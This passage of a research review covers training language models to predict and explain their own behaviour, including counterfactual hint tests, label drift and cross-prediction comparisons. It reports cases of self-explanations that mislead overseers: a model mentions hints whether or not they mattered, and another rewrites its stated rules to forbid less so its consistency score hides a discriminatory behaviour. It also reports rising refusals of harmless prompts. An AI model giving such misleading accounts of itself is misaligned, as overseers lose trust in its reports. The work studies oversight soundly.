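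The investigator then edits the prompt, collects new responses and checks whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. It runs five to eight experiments for training data and, to be more careful, ten to fifteen for test data. Finally, a judge rates how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the pipeline discards weakly supported cases.

The causes it finds can be hard to guess. One model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted". Another model invented a file name for a tool because it had been told to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing.

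Each investigation supplies two kinds of training example. The first is a counterfactual question. The model gets its own conversation, a description of the behaviour and its usual rate, and a proposed edit, and must predict whether the edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. The "no" cases come from edits that the investigator thought promising enough to test, so the model can't succeed just by spotting irrelevant changes. The second is an open-ended question about why the model behaved as it did. The target answer is a report that lists the causes, the experiments that support them and the hypotheses that failed.

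The researchers trained two models with supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen3-8B, Claude Opus 4.6 ran 28,330 investigations at about 90 cents each (roughly $26,000 in total), which yielded 36,824 yes-or-no training examples. The researchers also had the much larger Qwen3.5-397B investigate itself, which produced 40,368 examples. They did this because a small model might improve just by absorbing the judgement of a much stronger investigator, and because the developer of a frontier model would have no stronger investigator to use.

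### Yes-or-no predictions

The first test used planted hints, which the training had not deliberately included. In one set, the user described a personal conflict from a Reddit forum and gave an opinion on whether the poster was in the wrong. In the other, the prompt suggested an answer to an MMLU question, for example by attributing it to a Stanford professor. The model's answer agreed with the hint in every test case, but in half of them the model would have given the same answer without it. The model had to say whether removing the hint would change its answer.

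The table shows how often each model predicted that it would. A perfect predictor would score 100% where the hint mattered and 0% where it did not. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the same questions about the other models after reading their conversations.

| Predictor | User's opinion: mattered | User's opinion: did not | Exam hint: mattered | Exam hint: did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
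| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered that the hint mattered, while Qwen3.5-397B almost always answered that it didn't. Training made both models better at distinguishing the cases where it mattered from those where it didn't, but Qwen3.5-397B still missed 89% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its verdict. Karvonen and colleagues point out that its AUROC was better than these answers suggest. It tended to give "yes" a higher probability when the hint mattered, but seldom high enough for "yes" to be its answer. A developer with access to those probabilities might catch more cases by lowering the threshold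 for counting an answer as "yes".

Both models also improved substantially on investigations held out of training. Some came from WildChat, and others came from PETRI, an automated auditing tool that puts a model through multi-turn scenarios designed to test its alignment. The skill therefore carried over to behaviours, causes and conversations that were new to the models.

Zeng and colleagues tested a different kind of transfer, which may explain why they saw a collapse after supervised fine-tuning and Karvonen and colleagues did not. Karvonen and colleagues changed the subject matter but kept the form of the question, even in the hint tests, while Zeng and colleagues changed the form. Supervised fine-tuning on varied data may be enough for transfer to new subjects but not to new forms of question.

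### Explanations in the model's own words

Training a model to name a cause unprompted, as the giraffe example would require, worked much less well.

In the hint tests, the researchers asked each model why it had given its answer. They counted an explanation as correct if it attributed the answer to the hint when the hint had mattered and did not do so otherwise. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68. Opus 4.8 scored 0.64 when explaining the same answers, losing accuracy because it always attributed answers in the forum cases to the user's opinion.

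Qwen3-8B learned to mention hints, but not to recognise when they had affected its answers. After training, it attributed its verdicts on the forum posts to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and in 82% of those where it had not. Before training, both figures were 1%. An overseer who saw only the increase might think the model had become more honest, although its explanations were no more informative than before.

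The researchers also tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. They gave these readers a conversation, with or without the model's explanation, and asked how various edits would change the model's behaviour. Explanations from untrained models made no difference. Explanations from trained models helped weak readers but made strong readers less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

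These tests may understate what the models learned. The hint prompts were short and contained one obvious cue, while the training conversations were long and had several plausible causes. An explanation can also be correct without being enough for a reader to predict the effect of the particular edit they are asked about. When Karvonen and colleagues looked only at cases with a single clear trigger, the trained models named it more often than the untrained ones. They consider that result preliminary because the same pipeline produced both the training data and the test.

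The training targets may be part of the problem, since the investigator's explanations are less reliable than the measured yes-or-no labels. A model that learns to imitate these explanations will learn some of their mistakes, along with their confident tone.

### Could a strong model do as well from the transcript?

Opus 4.8 judged the models using only the text of the conversation and its general knowledge of how language models behave, with no special training on those models and no access to their activations. On the held-out investigations, both trained models scored within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8.

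The main test set excluded behaviours whose causes were vague, such as a loose association between several elements of a story and a character's name. With those cases included, the trained models moved slightly ahead of Opus, by 0.015 for Qwen3-8B and 0.033 for Qwen3.5-397B. The advantage came mainly from the vague cases, where Qwen3-8B scored 0.848 to Opus's 0.822, and Qwen3.5-397B scored 0.852 to Opus's 0.811. Training seems to help most with quirks that are hard to infer from the text.

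Opus did better on the exam hints, but the design of the test may have favoured it. The hints pointed to options at random, including correct ones, so the model's answer was more likely to be correct when the hint had made no difference. A strong reader that knows the subject could use the answer's correctness as a clue to whether the hint had mattered.

These margins are a weak reason to train the target to predict itself if the overseer has access to a model like Opus. The case is stronger if the overseer has no better reader. Training brought an 8-billion-parameter model roughly level with a frontier model on this task, and Qwen3.5-397B reached a similar level using only its own investigations. A developer could try the same method on its most capable model, although nobody has yet shown that this would make it outperform an equally capable reader.

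The comparison also favours the trained models, because they were trained on tens of thousands of examples of the target's behaviour and Opus was trained on none. If an outside model could learn just as much from those examples, the advantage would come from the data, not from which model was trained on it. All three projects tested this by training other models on the target's behaviour.

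## What if the training changes the behaviour being predicted?

Training a model to predict its own behaviour changes the same weights that produce that behaviour. Researchers usually collect the target answers by sampling the model before training starts, so the answers may be out of date by the time training ends. A model that had learned them perfectly would then predict how it behaved before training rather than how it behaves now.

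Suppose a model gives in to users in 30% of arguments, and training teaches it to report that figure. If the same training also lowers the rate to 10%, the report is wrong, but a test that compares it with the original measurement would mark it correct. Researchers can find the error only by measuring the behaviour again after training.

One remedy is to update the labels as the model changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that labels for this kind of training cannot be computed once and reused, and that the reward has to come from the model's own behaviour at each step. This can take a lot of compute when each label requires many runs. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, sampled the model again for every edit they tested, across thousands of investigations. The other remedy is to keep the behaviour from changing. To do this, *Training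 Language Models for Introspective Oversight* interleaves its training with on-policy distillation, a technique that pulls the assistant back towards its original responses.

### Training on a record of past behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar measured the drift in four models. They used yes-or-no test questions from Anthropic in 151 categories of behaviour. In some questions "yes" affirms the behaviour, and in others "no" does. For each category they calculated how much more often the model affirmed the behaviour when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". A model that affirms it 70% of the time with "yes" and 50% with "no" has a gap of 0.20. Models have similar overall rates of agreement but different gaps, so a model can't predict its own gaps from general knowledge about AI assistants.

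In each training example, the model was given several questions of one kind and had to predict how many out of 100 such questions it would answer "yes". The target was its own measured rate, such as 83. After training, the researchers measured the behaviour again and tested the models on 40 categories left out of the training data. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured gaps.

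| Model | Drift in the gap | Before training | After training, against old behaviour | After training, against new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.27 | +0.46 | +0.74 | +0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.05 | +0.76 | +0.94 | +0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.04 | −0.17 | +0.71 | +0.72 |

All four models became better at predicting themselves. Gemma and DeepSeek drifted little, so it hardly matters whether their predictions are scored against their old or new behaviour. It matters a good deal for Llama and Qwen2.5-72B. Blandfort and Pawar write that the trained Llama, which drifted most, partly describes the model it used to be. But its predictions fit its new behaviour much better than its old behaviour. Their description suits Qwen2.5-72B better, because its predictions fit its old behaviour more closely. Drift therefore makes scoring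 against the old behaviour unreliable, but it doesn't determine which behaviour a model's predictions will fit better.

Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. If researchers retrained the original model on the new behaviour, they would get another model, whose behaviour might differ again. The process settles only when the trained model's behaviour matches the labels it was trained on. Gemma's behaviour nearly matched its labels after one round of training.

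The gains were also narrow. Training on rates did not consistently improve the models' predictions about sycophancy or exam accuracy, and it made little difference when they could see the exact test items. The researchers also tried Binder and colleagues' kind of training, using 30,000 questions about properties of the model's next response. Accuracy on such questions rose from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 34.2% to 70.2% for Qwen3-30B. But when these models predicted their general tendencies from a description, the average correlation between their predictions and measured behaviour rose only from +0.18 to +0.19 for Llama and from +0.13 to +0.20 for Qwen.

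Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason, which they label an interpretation. When a model reads a prompt, its activations contain information about the response it is about to give, so training only has to connect that information to the model's prediction. But no single run of the network represents the rate at which the model gives in across hundreds of conversations. Training can only teach that rate as a fact, and learning one rate doesn't help the model predict another. Researchers could test this by looking for a model's rates in its activations, but Blandfort and Pawar left that for later work.

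### When descriptions follow the new behaviour

Guo and colleagues found that a model trained on an outdated answer key can describe its current behaviour more accurately than the behaviour recorded in the key. They trained Qwen3-8B separately on three tasks. The first used the exam questions with hints described earlier. The second asked for moral verdicts on forum posts, and a system prompt framed the story in a way that could affect the verdict. In the third, a system prompt gave the user a role, such as a teacher, that could affect whether the model refused a request. In each task, the model had to say whether and how its response would change without the hint or system prompt.

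The labels came from the original model, M₀, and stayed fixed. The training minimised this loss for the model M:

L(M) = E[−log p_M(e | q)] + λ · E[KL(p_M₀(y | x) ‖ p_M(y | x))]

The term before the plus sign is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where e is the labelled explanation and q is a question about the model's behaviour. The term after it is a behavioural regulariser, which penalises the model for departing from the original model's answers y to ordinary prompts x. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. If the original model gives answer A an 80% chance and answer B 20%, and the trained model gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. The weight of the penalty is λ, which was 1 in the main experiments.

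The penalty reduced drift but didn't eliminate it, and the remaining drift made a test possible. In the earlier example, the model answers A with the hint and B without it, so its label is "the response would change to B". If the model answers B either way after training, the correct description becomes "the response would not change". A trained model that gives this description is wrong according to the original label but right according to a new label based on its current behaviour.

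Guo and colleagues write "Self > Orig" when a model's explanations match its current behaviour more often than they match the original behaviour used to make its training labels. They call the underlying link between description and behaviour introspective coupling. The gap between the two match rates comes entirely from questions where drift in the model's behaviour has changed the correct answer. On those questions, the trained model's explanation matched its current behaviour rather than the original 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral verdicts and 63% for refusals. Across all the hint questions, about 88% of its explanations matched its current behaviour and 78.5% matched the original behaviour. Before training, the model scored only 14–18% on the three tasks, even with worked examples in the prompt.

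Without the regulariser, the result reversed, and the model described its former behaviour better than its current behaviour. During training on the hint questions, its agreement with the original model's answers also fell to about 54%, compared with about 86% with the regulariser. Even a weak regulariser was enough to prevent the reversal, as the model described its current behaviour better once the regulariser's weight, λ, reached about 0.005.

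### How accurate do the labels have to be?

Guo and colleagues hypothesised that coupling depends on whether the labels remain mostly true of the model as it changes. To test this, they rewrote the labels at every training step so that a chosen fraction matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were random wrong answers. Self > Orig appeared when at least 70% of the labels were right. At 60% or below, the explanations became inaccurate about both the current and the original behaviour. The model's answers matched the original model's only about half the time at every setting, so the result depended on how well the labels fitted the current model rather than how close that model stayed to the original.

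The 70% threshold is unlikely to hold generally. Guo and colleagues ran this experiment at five times their usual learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. At the usual rate, even very noisy labels did little damage to the explanations, so there was no threshold. In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on labels made from Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Qwen's explanations still matched its own current behaviour better than either original model's, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. A developer might therefore be able to reuse one set of labels across similar models, with some loss of accuracy.

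The researchers also looked for the link inside the network, using a technique called activation patching. They took pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question but not to the other. They copied activations from one question's run into the other's at a single layer and token, then measured how far the answer moved:

shift = (patched − target) / (source − target)

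Each term is the network's raw score for an output in one of three runs: the patched run, the receiving run without the patch, and the run that supplied the activations. A shift of 0 means the copying had no effect, and a shift of 1 means it fully reproduced the source question's output. The researchers then made the same copy while the model was answering the question about the hint, and measured how much its explanation shifted.

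Across layers and tokens, copied activations that changed the answer also tended to change the explanation (correlation 0.89), which suggests that the model uses some of the same computation for both. The correlation was 0.527 in the model trained without the regulariser and 0.20 in the original model. These figures are for the answer the model gives with the hint, but a correct explanation also depends on what it would answer without the hint. For the answer without the hint, the correlation appeared only when the researchers copied activations in one direction, and they could not explain why.

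They also found evidence against their hypothesis about labels. At high learning rates the model drifted far from the behaviour in its answer key. The hypothesis predicted that this would break the coupling, but the gap between Self and Orig widened. The explanations became less accurate by both keys, and their accuracy fell faster when measured against the old behaviour. A wider gap therefore doesn't mean the explanations are more accurate, so a developer would need to check the accuracy directly.

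The training method also mattered. Guo and colleagues mostly updated all the model's weights. When they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the result depended on the rank, which sets how much those added weights can represent. Behaviour drifted at every rank, but Self > Orig was absent up to rank 80 and appeared only from rank 96. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* uses a lower rank, 32, though its task is different and it takes separate measures against drift. Researchers who use low-rank LoRA can't assume that a model's descriptions of its behaviour will change as the behaviour does.

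### Behaviour learned from other training

Developers who train a model to explain itself usually also train it on other data, which may change its behaviour in ways they did not intend. Binder and colleagues used synthetic tasks to test whether a model's self-predictions follow such a change, and Guo and colleagues later tested this with material closer to ordinary development.

The researchers trained the model to give particular answers to multiple-choice questions about invented science, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal", so that it learned behaviour it could not have had before. At the same time, they trained it to explain the effect of hints on real exam questions, but never on the invented ones. The model then predicted with 90.5% accuracy how removing a hint would change its answers to the invented questions. It scored 79.8% on further invented questions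 that it had not seen in training. A model that had received only the explanation training did no better than chance at predicting these answers.

The researchers then mixed explanation training with four ordinary kinds of training data, including real chatbot conversations and warm, empathetic replies of a kind known to increase sycophancy. Behaviour shifted in all four cases, and the explanations shifted with it. A developer might use these explanations to monitor how a round of training has changed a model, without creating a new answer key. This would work only for effects that someone had thought to ask about, since each model learned to answer one kind of question about one kind of cue.

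The approach also needs behaviour that varies. The original model rarely switched from complying to refusing when its system prompt changed. The training data therefore contained almost no examples of this switch, and the trained model never predicted one. Zeng and colleagues had the same problem with self-preservation.

### Changing the behaviour on purpose

When a model's description doesn't match its behaviour, training can change either one. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, built a method that can do both. The model describes how it handles some type of request and, in a separate conversation, responds to a request of that type. A consistency score φ is high if the description correctly predicts the response, and reinforcement learning raises the average score. The direction of each update is:

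E[(∇ log p(y | x) + ∇ log p(y_meta | x_meta)) · φ]

Here y is the model's response to the request x, and y_meta is its description of its behaviour, given in reply to the question x_meta. Explanation training uses only the y_meta term, which moves the model's descriptions towards its behaviour. Behaviour training uses only the y term, which moves its behaviour towards its descriptions. Mixed training uses both terms.

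Pres and colleagues first tried explanation training on a task with exact answers. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to write out flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. The model also learned to state that chance for 50 of the coins, but was trained only on flips for the other 50. They used 40 of this second group for explanation training and the last ten to test whether the skill carried over.

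If the model writes h heads and t tails and states a chance p, the score is:

φ = [h log p + t log(1 − p)] / (h + t)

For a run with 70 heads and 30 tails, a stated chance of heads of 0.7 scores about −0.61, 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.3 scores −0.95. The stated chance that matches the model's own flips scores highest, so nobody has to supply the true value.

On the ten held-out coins, the fit between the model's stated chances and its own flips rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64. An R² of 1 would mean every stated chance was exactly right, and 0 would mean they were no more accurate than giving the average for every coin. A comparison model trained directly on the true chances of the other 90 coins reached 0.62. Ten coins are too few to rank the two methods, but the model seems to have learned about as much from its own behaviour as it would have from the correct answers. A penalty kept its coin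 flips from drifting while its stated chances changed.

### Rules that fit because they forbid less

The same researchers then applied the method to safety rules, where no formula can measure consistency. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to state in two or three sentences what it would and would not do for a type of request, such as requests that could involve discrimination. Eight copies of the model, each instructed to take a different moral outlook, then judged whether the model's response to an actual request followed the rule it had stated, and the average of their verdicts was the score.

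Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as an outside auditor, tested the rules by reading each one and writing new requests close to the boundary it implied, some that the model should refuse and some that it should accept. Before explanation training, the model refused only 36% of the requests that it should refuse under its rules. Afterwards it refused 92%, and it still accepted 99% of those it should accept.

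The model's rules became more accurate partly because they prohibited less. In one case, a user asked the model to read applicants' personal statements for "cultural fit" and highlight minority candidates who might struggle with a university's traditional values. The original model had a rule against promoting discrimination but offered to help anyway. After explanation training it still offered to help, but its rule for this type of request now mentioned suicide instructions, recipes for explosives and the home addresses of public figures instead. The consistency score rose from 0 to 1, so an overseer who saw only the score might think the problem had gone away. An overseer who read the new rule closely could infer that the model might screen applicants this way.

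Behaviour training changed how the model behaved, and it refused the request about applicants. The share of successful attacks on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, though this benchmark alone isn't enough to establish how much safer the model became. The model also refused 10% of a sample of harmless prompts from real users, up from 1%. Mixed training gave a compromise in which 3.5% of HarmBench attacks succeeded, the model refused 7% of harmless prompts, and 91% of the auditor's predicted refusals were correct.

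After behaviour training alone, that last figure was 62%. A control version did slightly better, although its training rewarded responses that the model judged it would endorse, without reference to any stated rule. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the model's general sense of how it ought to respond, rather than from training it to follow its own descriptions.

Rewarding consistency can also produce a model whose description of its behaviour is perfectly accurate but useless. A model is consistent if it refuses everything and says so, or if it describes all its conduct as following the principle "be safe". In early attempts, the models often drifted towards such vague principles. The researchers responded by asking for specific criteria, penalising unnecessary refusals and using judges with conflicting outlooks, who are less likely to agree that a vague rule has been followed.

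These measures worked less well on Qwen3-8B, which complied with nearly every training request. Almost any permissive rule fit its behaviour, so training did little to favour a precise one. To test a model's rule about refusing, the training data needs to include requests that the model refuses, preferably ones close to the boundary between refusing and complying.

### Simpler behaviour or better self-knowledge?

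A model can also become better at predicting itself by becoming easier to predict. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, studied this possibility in small networks that recognised handwritten digits, classified photographs or judged whether film reviews were positive. They gave each network the extra task of predicting some of its own activations, and trained it on both tasks at once:

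L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n)(â − a)²

L_c is the error on the main task, a is the list of n activations, â is the network's prediction of them, and the weights w_c and w_s set the importance of each task. Training can reduce the squared error by improving the prediction â or by changing the activations a. If all the activations were always zero, the network could predict them perfectly, but it could not tell a 3 from an 8. Training on the main task prevents this but still allows the activations to become somewhat simpler.

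The networks did become simpler. Premakumar and colleagues measured the spread of the weights in the final layer, which is narrower when more weights are close to zero. They also estimated the real log canonical threshold, a measure of how many parameters a network effectively uses. Both were lower in networks that predicted themselves, and the threshold generally fell further when self-prediction counted for more in training. Accuracy on the main task mostly changed little, although the smallest digit-recognition networks failed to learn it when self-prediction counted for too much.

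Premakumar and colleagues suggest that such networks should also be easier for others to predict, but they did not test this. Their comparison networks had no extra task, so some of the simplification might come from having a second task of any kind. The networks were also very small by today's standards, and they predicted activations rather than behaviour.

Language models trained on a fixed answer key face less direct pressure to simplify their behaviour, because changing it doesn't improve their score against old labels. They may still become more predictable as a side effect. On the demographic-bias evaluation, training Gemma-4-31B on its own rates raised the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour by 0.408. But Blandfort and Pawar found that the average behaviour of other models, which can be measured without asking Gemma anything, also became a better predictor of Gemma's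 behaviour, by 0.119, because Gemma had become more typical. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.289 that might reflect self-knowledge. The same calculation leaves 0.092 of Llama's gain of 0.218. When they trained Llama to predict properties of single responses instead, no gain remained after the subtraction.

Guo and colleagues checked for the same effect in their hint experiment by training a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B to explain the drifted model's behaviour. It scored 78.5%, the same score the drifted model got when explaining the original. The new behaviour was therefore no easier to learn than the old, so simplification can't account for the 88% that the drifted model scored on itself.

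In the experiments by Pres and colleagues, the answer depended on which side the training changed. They had Gemini predict whether the model would refuse 400 borderline requests, with and without its stated rules. Without the rules, Gemini's accuracy was 73.0% for the original model, 73.2% after explanation training and 78.5% after behaviour training. To measure what the rules added, the researchers divided the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

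gain = (accuracy with rule − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain was 0.81 after explanation training, which corresponds to about 95% accuracy with the rules. After behaviour training it was −0.29, or about 72% accuracy, so Gemini predicted the model's behaviour better without the model's description of itself. Behaviour training had made the model more predictable, but an overseer could get that benefit without asking the model anything.

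## Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

Researchers have found that a model predicts itself clearly better than another model can on some tasks but has no advantage on others, and they don't yet agree on why. If a model learns to predict itself only from thousands of examples of its own behaviour, any other capable model could learn the same thing from them.

The cross-prediction test checks whether a model predicts itself better than another model can. Researchers train models A and B on the same questions and answers about A's behaviour, then ask both to predict A's behaviour on new prompts. The own-model advantage is the margin by which A outperforms B. If both models rely only on the training examples, A should have no consistent advantage. If A does better even though B is just as capable, A has probably used information about itself that the examples don't contain,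 so researchers treat this result as evidence of privileged access.

### Llama against GPT-4o

Binder and colleagues introduced the test to this line of work. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict properties of its own short outputs, such as the second character. This training slightly changed how Llama behaved, so they trained GPT-4o on the behaviour of the trained Llama rather than the original. That should have helped GPT-4o a little, because the test questions were also about the trained Llama. Both models received the same number and mix of examples.

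On kinds of prompt that neither model had seen in training, Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%, even though GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. When the researchers swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%.

Running the test in both directions matters because one model may simply be a better predictor, or easier to predict. Suppose accuracy is the sum of the predictor's general skill, the ease of predicting the target, and a bonus for predicting oneself. Averaging the two margins cancels everything except the bonus:

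bonus = ½ [(A on A − B on A) + (B on B − A on B)]

For Llama and GPT-4o this gives ½ [(48.5 − 31.8) + (49.4 − 36.6)], or about 15 points.

GPT-4 also predicted itself better than other models predicted it. GPT-3.5's advantage was statistically significant but, at 0.8 points, too small to be useful. Binder and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was not capable enough to work out its answer internally and then extract a property of that answer.

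They tested several other explanations for the advantage:

- **Too little data for the outsider.** GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped improving meaningfully after 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%.
- **A head start.** Llama might have known more about itself before the training began. But before training, only GPT-4o predicted itself better than the baseline of always giving the most common answer, and only slightly. Training on their own behaviour also improved the models far more than training on another model's did.
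- **More predictable behaviour.** Training might have made each model's outputs less varied. The researchers resampled the prompts so that outputs were about equally varied before and after training, and the results held.

Self-prediction training also produced more accurate probabilities than cross-prediction training. For the second letter of an animal's name, the self-trained Llama's probabilities were off by 8.7 percentage points on average. After cross-prediction training, the error was 21.3 points, barely better than with no training. The self-trained models also gave reasonable probabilities to their second and third most likely answers, which their training data did not record.

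Binder and colleagues define a fact as introspective only if a stronger model could not report it even when given all of the first model's training data. Their test is less strict, because GPT-4o received examples of Llama's behaviour, not the text Llama had learned from. The researchers assume that the examples are roughly as useful as that text, which is plausible for the second letter of an animal's name but hard to verify.

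### Predicting changed behaviour

Binder and colleagues also checked whether a model's predictions about itself change when its behaviour changes. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples were ordinary prompts and answers, with no questions about what the model would do. This training changed GPT-4o's answers to prompts outside the examples too. If it used to continue a list of countries with Somalia and now continued it with China, the correct prediction for the second letter of its answer would change from "o" to "h".

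On prompts where the answer had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. GPT-4 gave similar results, and GPT-3.5 gave weaker ones. Guo and colleagues later found the same pattern with hints on exam questions in Qwen3-8B and in four other models with up to 32 billion parameters.

A model that had memorised facts about its earlier behaviour would not update its predictions like this. The experiment is only indirect evidence of privileged access, though, because it did not test whether another model could predict the changed GPT-4o. Binder and colleagues argue that another model trained on the same 1,000 responses would be unlikely to change in the same way on other prompts.

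### Where the advantage disappears

Binder and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction on a task much closer to what overseers care about. They trained models to predict whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would make them switch answers. Llama predicted its own switching with 74.5% accuracy, against a 50% baseline, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's switching with 76.5% accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues trained models to estimate how often an edit to a prompt would change an answer. Qwen3-8B predicted Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour better than Llama itself did, but they did find an advantage for self-prediction when they paired Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that success depends at least as much on the predictor's general ability as on whether it is predicting itself.

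Karvonen and colleagues tested this on unexpected behaviours their CHIVE pipeline had found in ordinary conversations. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 examples of Qwen's behaviour, and separately trained both on the same number of examples of Llama's, keeping all other training choices identical. They then asked the models about roughly 1,400 to 1,500 new edits for each target. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. All four trained versions came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either target.

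The examples described each model as it was before training, so changes in its behaviour during training might have hidden an advantage in predicting itself. In a preliminary experiment, Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty that kept Qwen's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, but its predictions did not improve.

### Similar models predict each other better

A model is more similar to itself than to any other model. If models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, model A will predict its own behaviour better than model B can, even if A has no special access to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) introduced a test that takes this into account.

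They used 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and gave them no extra training. Some were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. One experiment used pairs of sentences that differ slightly, where one is grammatical and the other is not. The researchers measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences:

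Δ = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The other measure comes from asking the model which sentence is better, or whether each is acceptable. If models have privileged access, a model's answers should follow its own Δ more closely than they follow a near-twin's.

Similar models predicted each other better, but a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself. After accounting for similarity, a model's stated preferences fitted its own probabilities slightly less well than expected. Correlations between stated and direct preferences were weak, never exceeding 0.25, whether within one model or between two. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result.

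The result does not contradict Binder and colleagues, because these models had no self-prediction training, and Binder's models also predicted themselves poorly before training. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger or closed models might behave differently. Their more serious objection is that the original test compared models from different families without measuring how similar they were.

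### Explanations from the model and from outsiders

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a small own-model advantage in models that had no special training. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a case that differed in at most two characteristics, both with and without seeing the explanation. The gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation produced, the same measure Pres and colleagues used for stated rules. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Across the 18 models, explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%.

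Any sensible explanation might help with such predictions, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell in all five families they tested, most for GPT-5 models (from 35.9% to 31.7%) and least for Gemma 3 models (from 35.0% to 33.2%). Some models had access to the reasoning they had written before answering, which may have given them an advantage. But the Gemma 3 models do not write such reasoning, and their own explanations still had an advantage of 1.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 2.6).

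The substitute explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of the original ones, so other models could supply most of what made the explanations useful. These models also had a harder task than in a cross-prediction test, because they had no examples of the original model's behaviour to learn from. A model trained on such examples might produce explanations as useful as the originals.

Explanations also led all five predictors to the wrong answer in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, its answer changed to swerving into the men.

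Self-descriptions were even less useful when models had to reproduce another model's preferences in general. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) had ten models describe themselves, then gave each description to other models as a system prompt. Those models answered 110 questions about preferences, such as whether a headline should use a rounded or an exact figure. On average, the descriptions did not bring their answers any closer to those of the model described. Descriptions based on a record of that model's choices did not help either, whether it or another model wrote them. Descriptions written by models that had been given an explicit set of preferences did transfer those preferences well, which shows that models could follow a description when it was informative. Babu and colleagues point out that an accurate description can still leave out too much for another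 model to reproduce the behaviour.

### Does a model know when it will be right?

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for private information without asking models to report anything. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using activations from the end of the question, before any answer. Some probes used the target's own activations, and others used those of a different model processing the same question. The main experiments used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

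Across all the questions, probes on the target's own activations had no consistent advantage. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so if Gemma's activations indicate that Gemma will fail, they also indicate that Llama will probably fail.

The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the target's own activations now gave better predictions than the other model's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The difference was near zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that the advantage reflects whether the model has retrieved the fact. On maths problems there was still no advantage.

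The factual advantage is real but small. In a later comparison that included a 32-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of Gemma's own probe on one trivia dataset was 0.034 higher than that of the best outside probe. That is 6.8% of the gap between the outside probe and a perfect score, which implies that the outside probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53, both close to chance. The choice of questions also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any information it has about the other model's success now points to the wrong answer. The result still suggests that models contain some private information about their own success, but it doesn't show that they can put it into words.

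### The results side by side

Later sections cover two of the table's results in detail. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) focused on internal computations but also tested whether models could predict the effect of removing a hint. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* compared its observer with outside models trained on the same data.

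| Study | What is predicted | What the predictor has | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Property of a short output | Prompt | Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o | Advantage of 17 points for Llama, 13 for GPT-4o |
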